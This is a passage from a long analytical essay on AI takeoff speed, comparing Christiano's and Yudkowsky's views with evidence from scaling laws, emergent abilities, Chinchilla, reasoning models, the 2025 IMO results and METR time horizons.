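| HumanEval, easiest group | At most 1/1,000 | GPT-4 did worse than predicted |
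| HumanEval, other four groups | At most 1/1,000 | Almost as accurate as the third-easiest |
| HumanEval, 15 hardest problems | No forecast | – |
| Hindsight Neglect | No forecast reported | GPT-4 reversed a downward trend |

Hindsight Neglect came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Among the smaller models, performance fell as size increased, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

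The exclusion of the hardest problems matters more for takeoff. A model that never solves a problem gives no pass rate to extrapolate, so OpenAI fitted its law only to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore works for abilities that small models already have to a slight degree, but Yudkowsky was worried about abilities they don't have at all.

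GPT-4's exam results are harder to interpret. It scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, whereas its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. The score itself rose by 40%, from 213 to 298 out of 400. Most human candidates score between those two numbers, so a moderate gain moved the model past most of them. GPT-4's abilities did not all improve sharply at once. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, and its competitive programming rating rose from 260 to 392, which still left it in the bottom 5%. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders could not apply Christiano's test of whether the gains were on trend.

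### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), published the year before GPT-4 came out, lists dozens of tasks that small models failed and larger ones could do. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

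One example is three-digit addition and subtraction. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. At around 10²² operations, models from three families did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but they did far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³. A way of prompting could also be emergent, as asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only from about 10²³ operations.

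Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 could not beat chance at any size. Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a design much like GPT-3's, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in training. Christiano can point out that scale was enough, and Yudkowsky can point out that the people who built GPT-3 had not predicted this.

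Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. They replotted the results on continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and found mostly smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They allowed that some real discontinuities could exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats the matter as contested.

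Multi-step tasks show how scoring can create a jump. If a model has an independent probability $p$ of getting each step right, and one mistake fails the task, it completes an $n$-step task with probability $p^n$. In the hypothetical example below, accuracy per step rises in equal increments.

| Accuracy per step | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps right out of 20 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
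| Success on a 5-step task | 33% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 66% | 77% | 90% |
| Success on a 20-step task | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 36% | 67% |
| Success on a 100-step task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 13% |

Progress on the 20-step task is a straight line if the model gets partial credit, but if it gets credit only for finishing the task, it looks useless for the first half of the table and then improves quickly. Scores on longer tasks rise later. This fits the arithmetic results, since the ability to do four- and five-digit sums appeared only in the largest GPT-3 model, which used about 13 times the compute of the model where three-digit sums appeared. Taking logarithms removes the effect, because the logarithm of $p^n$ is $n$ times the logarithm of $p$. This is one reason OpenAI's law for the logarithm of the pass rate could work.

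Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility and called it at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to get a long answer entirely right. They had also measured loss on six of the emergent tasks. Loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they could not use it to predict when the scores would rise.

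In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation. They took models at intermediate points in training and scored them on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, by accuracy, by the probability of the right answer, and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. All three measures began to improve markedly only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. They argue that an ability depends on reaching that loss, whatever the model's size. Once the level is known, the ability's arrival is easier to forecast, but finding the level requires first training a model that reaches it.

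Experiments on small models also suggest that some jumps are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their scores fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, each model's worst error on any single token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output.

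Loss can fall smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarizes a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that networks learn separate skills, each quite abruptly, in order of how often the skills are useful. If a model learns a thousand such skills one after another and each lowers the loss slightly, the many small drops look like a smooth curve.

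For takeoff, it also matters which measure corresponds to effects on the world. Even if the jump on the 20-step task is an artefact of scoring, it can still be dangerous if the task is breaking into a bank, where completing only some of the steps achieves nothing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a score shows about mastery of the task. But the jump in the table would not surprise anyone who had been measuring single steps. Graphs of emergent abilities also usually put compute on a logarithmic scale, so a leap between neighbouring points can require much more compute. PaLM's success at Word in Context took about ten times the compute of the next smaller PaLM.

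### Predicting task scores from loss

Since 2025, researchers have tested more systematically how well loss predicts performance on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance, suitably transformed, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

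Forecasts also become less accurate as the gap in compute grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how well models trained with less compute predict the pass rate of a model trained with more. On its benchmark, forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, was therefore unusually good, and it applied to problems chosen because they were measurable.

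Part of the trouble is that average loss discards information. Two models can have the same average loss even though one is better at code and the other at history. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the usual method, which predicts scores from average loss using an S-shaped curve, is too rigid. It proposes predicting them from the losses on individual tokens and the model's past scores.

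The most encouraging result for forecasters is a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on this finding. It makes loss a good guide to whether two such models are equally capable, but doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a loss nobody has yet reached.

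Small experiments can also mislead when the models are badly tuned. When the same researchers tried only 4 or 16 training settings at each model size, they could not see a scaling law in the loss. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Some of the irregularity in earlier work may therefore come from poor tuning of small models.

Researchers may forecast abilities better by looking inside a model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports experiments on small transformers in which a known internal mechanism forms before the ability that depends on it. Across 80 training runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which the precursor appeared, so a precursor at step 10,000 meant an ability at about step 11,900. The loss curve gave no advance warning. The method has not been shown to work on the largest models. It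 also requires researchers to know the precursor already, and nobody knows the precursor for an ability such as deceiving an overseer.

### A smooth law for one kind of data

Most of this evidence comes from models trained on text. A commenter told Nesov that other data might not follow such a smooth law, and concluded that scaling laws do not imply a slow takeoff. The argument assumes that details of a network's design matter little compared with compute and data.

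Another commenter questioned the premise, arguing that different designs follow separate curves, so a new one might outperform the transformer as clearly as the transformer outperformed simpler networks. A respondent compared five designs, including GPT-3's and a newer one called Mamba. The compute they needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of only about six, and their curves rarely crossed, as if a better design multiplied the available compute by a constant. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, six times the compute lowers loss by about 9%. The respondent conceded that the result was probably mostly a selection effect, and that the multiplier might change at larger scales.

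On data, the critic has the better argument. Nesov, who had granted the point, suggested that data from formal proofs, or from reinforcement learning in an environment that requires general reasoning, could break the trend. Later results support the concern. The match that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found between loss and ability holds only while the data stays the same, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that different pretraining data can give different task results for equal compute. A company that changes what its models learn from cannot assume its old forecasts still apply. Companies have since made such a change with reasoning models, which learn partly by reinforcement.

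The objection removes a reason to expect a slow takeoff but gives no reason to expect a fast one. A law for new data might also be smooth, and Christiano's main argument, that crowded fields have few large gains left, never depended on the shape of the loss curve.

### What each side can claim from GPT-3 and GPT-4

Christiano can claim that the trend held. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold range of compute, and much of its programming ability across a thousandfold range. GPT-4 was still a transformer that learned mainly by predicting text, and it was far more useful than GPT-3. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view that fixing GPT-3's failings required a big design innovation, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4's design secret.

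Yudkowsky can argue that a smooth loss curve does not rule out a threshold in ability. Forecasters have done well at predicting abilities they had already named and could measure in small models, but much less well at predicting others. Safety researchers cannot yet use a model's predicted loss to list what it will be able to do.

Emergent abilities are weaker evidence for his deeper claim, that general intelligence has a core which starts to work once enough pieces are in place. Several of Wei and colleagues' tasks improved at about the same scale, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. But across all the tasks done from a few examples alone, the scale at which abilities emerged ranged from about 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. If the lack of a single core had held back all these abilities, they should have emerged at much more similar scales.

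None of this measures how fast a takeoff would be. Human researchers took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If automated researchers made the same progress in three months, loss could be just as predictable from compute, but people would have about a twelfth of the time to respond to any new abilities.

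## Chinchilla and what it showed about the field

GPT-3's loss stayed close to the trend in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, but OpenAI had used much of its training compute badly, as the other leading laboratories did for most of the next two years. The law accurately predicted how models built in one way would perform, but nobody had noticed that there was a better way to build them.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind exposed the mistake in March 2022 with *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They asked how a laboratory should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. For the same compute, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. Most of the largest models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whether they had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, or 530 billion, like Microsoft and Nvidia's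 Megatron-Turing NLG.

### Finding the best model size

DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute. In the first, the researchers trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget has too little capacity, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so loss is lowest at a size in between. In the third, they fitted a single formula for loss to the results of all the runs.

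Each method gives two exponents, one for how model size should grow with compute and one for how the amount of text should grow.

| Method | Exponent for size | Exponent for text | Ten times the compute buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 × size, 3.2 × text |
| Best size for each fixed budget | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 × size, 3.2 × text |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 × size, 3.5 × text |
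| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 × size, 1.9 × text |

With all three of its methods, DeepMind estimated that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. The difference from the 2020 law becomes large as compute grows. With a hundred times the compute, a laboratory following the 2020 law would make its model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text, whereas DeepMind's estimate was that it should increase both about tenfold.

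The fitted formula is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

for a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens. $E$ is the floor under the loss. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last is the extra loss from limited text. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

DeepMind tested its result against Gopher, its largest model. It trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text, using roughly the same compute.

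| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher was losing almost five times as much from limited text as from limited size. To find the best division of a fixed budget, suppose the model grows by 1% and the text shrinks by 1%. The size term then falls by about $\alpha$ percent and the text term rises by about $\beta$ percent. At the best division these changes cancel:

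$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Combined with the compute budget, this condition implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is close to one half because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are similar.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

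Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. The formula had predicted a fall in loss of only about 3%, so a small change in loss again went with a considerable change in test scores. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run, because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

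These scores came earlier than forecasters expected. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded the second forecast 15 months early. But Gopher had already exceeded the first, so Chinchilla's better use of compute explains only part of the surprise.

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was also not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a newer version of the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that this change improves results by itself. DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at full scale. In a smaller experiment that isolated the effect of model size better, it trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, about a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute. One had 4.7 billion parameters, the best size according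 to the 2020 law, and the other had 2.8 billion, the best size according to DeepMind's own estimate. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the 2020 law was wrong

DeepMind attributed its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, so that training ends with fine adjustments. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so their short runs ended before the learning rate had fallen far enough. DeepMind argued that this made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between short and long runs.

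Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result and corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for model size on one of their two web-text datasets.

| Step | Exponent for size |
|---|---|
| Original 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
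| Shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues adjusted their raw figure of 0.88 to 0.73. DeepMind's explanation accounts for very little of the gap, and the last step reaches DeepMind's exponent without lowering the learning rate. The warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, mattered more. In 2020 it was so long that small models needed extra text just to get through it. Small models therefore seemed to need almost as much text as large ones, and the need for text appeared to barely grow with scale.

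Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the error to how the 2020 study counted parameters. The count left out embeddings, the numbers that represent each item in a model's vocabulary, which make up much of a very small model but almost none of a large one. When Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to simulate runs over the 2020 range of sizes, without counting embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. The 2020 exponent therefore described small models fairly well when embeddings were excluded, but it did not apply to large ones.

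The two explanations overlap, because both involve parts of the network that matter much more at small scale. They differ in how much of the error they attribute to the training settings. In either case, finding the mistake took little compute. The largest measurements in Porian and colleagues' fit used about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, a twenty-thousandth of what it took to train Gopher.

### Epoch AI's correction

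DeepMind's paper also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the results of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. DeepMind had rounded $\beta$ from 0.285 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical amount of text. Its fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best answer, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed. One sign of this was the paper's range for the size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which is so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

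If Chinchilla had divided its compute optimally, the two sides of the balance condition would be equal, but the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046. They imply that Chinchilla was still much too large and that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. This is inconsistent with DeepMind's other two methods, which favoured roughly the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla was trained on. With Epoch AI's constants, both sides are 0.028.

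| | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| $A$ and $\alpha$ | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| $B$ and $\beta$ | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
| Predicted loss of Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Predicted loss of an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 |
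| Compute needed to match Gopher's loss, as a share of Gopher's | a quarter | half |

Epoch AI's exponent for size is 0.51, give or take 0.02, which still supports the main finding that size and text should grow together. But Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher falls by more than half, from 0.056 to 0.026. The correction also changes what the row for an infinitely large model means. With the published constants, no model trained on only 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, however large it was, but with the corrected ones, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could, using roughly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

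Later work mostly supports the Chinchilla rule but casts doubt on its precision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the rule holds up under sizeable changes to the inputs. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that choices about training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. It found no set of choices that guarantees a good fit.

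### How much compute it saved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that following DeepMind's rule instead of the 2020 law cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and by a factor of four for one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model of 2022. The two rules differ little for small models but more as compute grows, so following the 2020 law wasted more compute with each larger model.

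Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate the compute saving at 3.7-fold for 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. That estimate uses the published constants, and Epoch AI's constants give about 2.4-fold instead. For Gopher, the table above implies a fourfold or twofold saving, so DeepMind wasted between half and three quarters of the compute it spent on the model.

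That is a lot of money, but not an extraordinary technical gain. Christiano had told Filan that finding an overlooked idea worth as much as a computer ten times bigger would be exceptional, and this one was worth much less. The gain was about the size of the Atari improvement that Yudkowsky accepted as normal. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so a twofold to fourfold saving equals 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress.

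### A correction or an oversight

Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange ended four months before DeepMind's paper appeared, so the paper's implications for either position are inferred from their 2021 arguments.

Someone who expects continuous progress can treat Chinchilla as a measured correction. DeepMind kept the transformer and the basic training method but changed how it divided its compute. It used small models to predict the improvement before training the large one. No new kind of ability appeared at a threshold. Other developers could adopt the rule as soon as they read the paper, so DeepMind gained no lasting lead. This fits a field in which many teams each contribute a modest improvement.

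Someone who expects sharp gains can point to how long the mistake lasted. If so many well-funded teams could miss a cheap test for two years, they may be missing others. Language modelling in 2021 was among the most crowded fields in AI by Christiano's own ranking, and how to divide compute between model size and training text was one of the most expensive decisions a laboratory made. OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Israeli company AI21 all trained very large models on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. Pearce and Song write that the conflicting estimates led to "vast amounts of compute" being used inefficiently, although they draw no conclusion about takeoff.

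Christiano has a partial answer, because he thought even the language modelling of 2021 was far less crowded than a field close to transformative AI would be. The episode does count against the stronger claim that competition quickly removes any valuable inefficiency. But it gives little support to the idea that a single overlooked discovery could bring a thousandfold gain, since the gain the laboratories missed was twofold to fourfold.

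Several such oversights could still matter if someone found them all at once. Five independent gains, each equivalent to doubling compute, would together equal 32 times the compute. If each were equivalent to quadrupling it, the total would be about 1,000 times. Automated researchers who rechecked every standard assumption might find such gains within months. The total would probably be smaller in practice, because improvements often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations separately and found gains that multiply to 21.7-fold, but the total gain was 7.9-fold when they combined the innovations.

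### A few innovations and steadily growing gains

Gundlach and colleagues also wanted to explain, more broadly, where software progress had come from. Ho and colleagues had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient in their use of training compute between 2012 and 2023. That gain supports Christiano's picture of a crowded field if it came from hundreds of small improvements, but if it came from a handful of discoveries, progress is less steady than the yearly average makes it look.

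The researchers removed well-known improvements, such as newer ways of encoding word order, from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, training models of up to 29 million parameters. The avoidable part of the loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage widens as compute grows. The advantage was about eightfold at a high loss, 29-fold at a lower one and, by extrapolation, 77-fold at the compute typical of 2017.

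Extending the curves to 2023 gives the following breakdown. Because the gains multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the 2020 law to DeepMind's rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

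Two innovations account for 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. This is the best quantitative support for the view that a few discoveries matter much more than the rest.

The figures depend on extrapolating from models that take a few hours to train to ones that use about a hundred thousand times as much compute or more. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860, though the two large innovations account for most of the total in every case. The study also leaves out improvements in training data and everything after 2023. Christiano had estimated the transformer's advantage at only about a factor of three. These results suggest he underestimated it, but he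 was comparing transformers with LSTMs that researchers had kept improving, while Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used a basic LSTM from before the transformer.

The concentration of gains in a few innovations is also less of a problem for Christiano's view than it first appears. The transformer's advantage over earlier designs grew as companies bought more compute, so it was much smaller at the budgets of 2017 than six years later. Although the discovery was sudden, its effects were gradual, as Christiano expected of innovations. A future design could break this pattern if it appeared when budgets were already enormous, because its full-scale advantage would be available immediately, even if it had looked unimpressive in small experiments.

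The same finding means that a smooth rise in software efficiency can come from steadily growing compute budgets, without a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern models that each use more compute than the last. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary transformers. The researchers infer that software progress might slow if the supply of compute stopped growing.

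### Whether text would run out

DeepMind's rule also made text look scarce. A laboratory with a hundred times the compute needed ten times as much text under the new rule, compared with 3.5 times as much under the 2020 law. DeepMind estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, 15 times what Chinchilla had used, and called for more work on collecting large, high-quality data sets.

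In July 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in "chinchilla's wild implications" that language models were now limited by data rather than model size, and raised the possibility that developers were running out of text. A shortage would matter to the takeoff dispute because companies could not keep moving down the same smooth curve just by spending more. Progress would slow until someone found another source of training data, and the old curve would be a poor guide to what happened after that.

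As Besiroglu and colleagues point out, nostalgebraist relied on the published constants, which make the shortage of text look worse than it was. Under the published formula, the trillion-parameter model would need 94 trillion tokens, rather than the 21 trillion it would need under the corrected one. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the error, because the demand for text grows with the square root of compute under both formulas.

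Developers soon found far more text than they had been using. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists a 2024 version of Meta's Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. Meta deliberately went far beyond the best ratio because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same text would be enough to train a model with 750 billion parameters, which would take more than 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

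Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that the benefit drops off significantly only after about four passes. Because the need for text grows only with the square root of compute, four passes would stretch a fixed supply to cover roughly 16 times as much compute. At the rate budgets have been growing, this would postpone the limit by a few years.

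Better text can partly make up for having too little of it. One research group claimed in 2024 that its filtered web data made training ten times more efficient, though Gundlach and colleagues note that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another. They also cite a September 2026 article by Patel and Han titled "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". On that view, data had become the main source of improvement four years after nostalgebraist identified it as the main constraint. Both claims can be true, because improving an input helps most when that input is scarce.

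Outsiders cannot easily judge how much suitable text remains in 2026, because leading companies rarely disclose their training data. The shortage did not stop progress in the years after 2022, and companies have since relied less on human writing by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

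## Reasoning models and the trend since 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, followed by o1 in December and o3 in April 2025. Earlier models learned mostly by predicting text that people wrote. Reasoning models start the same way, but developers then use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering.

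The method suits problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the computer marks them, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. The method resembles the training on many small tasks that Christiano forecast in 2022.

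Reasoning models also use far more compute to answer a question, because they can write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that o1 thought for seconds, while the company's experimental model from July 2025 thought for hours.

A new method could break the trend that held for text, as Nesov had suggested, so it tests both sides of the takeoff dispute. Christiano's argument implies that a new method in a crowded field brings a modest gain that rivals soon match, while Yudkowsky's allows for a large gain. Christiano had explained the leaps in Go and Atari by saying that few people had worked on those games, but this explanation is much weaker for language models in 2024.

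### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already recorded a disagreement about AI's progress in mathematics. In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Those might take decades to settle, but they found a quicker test in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students write proofs for six problems over two days.

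Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (early 2022). He put the chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Both therefore thought it unlikely. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years at only 4%.

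He measured what the winner would gain in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

A gold medal would count as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, and four years without one would count as about an eighth of a bit for Christiano. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Christiano soon stopped advising observers to update this way, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

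He also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than slow, smooth scaling does. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he thought he would learn little from the result about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because there had been little investment in AI that proves theorems.

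In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six problems. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. A commenter under Christiano's post later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed this.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress in ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50, a rating he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. Google's specialized system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and a Google language model had solved one rated 30, from a US national contest, in May 2025. The results therefore only confirmed that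 the limit of AI's ability lay somewhere between "medium" and "brutal" problems. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since each model was allowed only one submission and solved five problems without a gap in its logic.

Christiano had anticipated this kind of luck, writing in the comments that his probability for gold came mostly from the chance that one of the four exam papers would be easy for a machine. No AI even found the right answer to the hardest problem of 2025.

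Epoch AI's argument concerns how much July 2025 added to what people knew in June, whereas the bet was about what people expected in 2021. Most of the surprising progress came between 2021 and June 2025, so the bet's result still counts as a bit of evidence. One of Christiano's caveats is also less convincing because the winning models were general language models from two of the richest laboratories, not specialized provers from a neglected area of research. The final steps were fairly small, so the episode shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it was discontinuous.

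### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure for tracking the trend across many models. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and each model by the length of task it can handle.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve can be written as

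$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AIs are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours but might take an experienced colleague much less.

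In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is growth of about 3.6-fold a year. They had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, and the latter is growth of about 17-fold a year. The choice of tasks affects these figures, as the older set gave 109 days for the period since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
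|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

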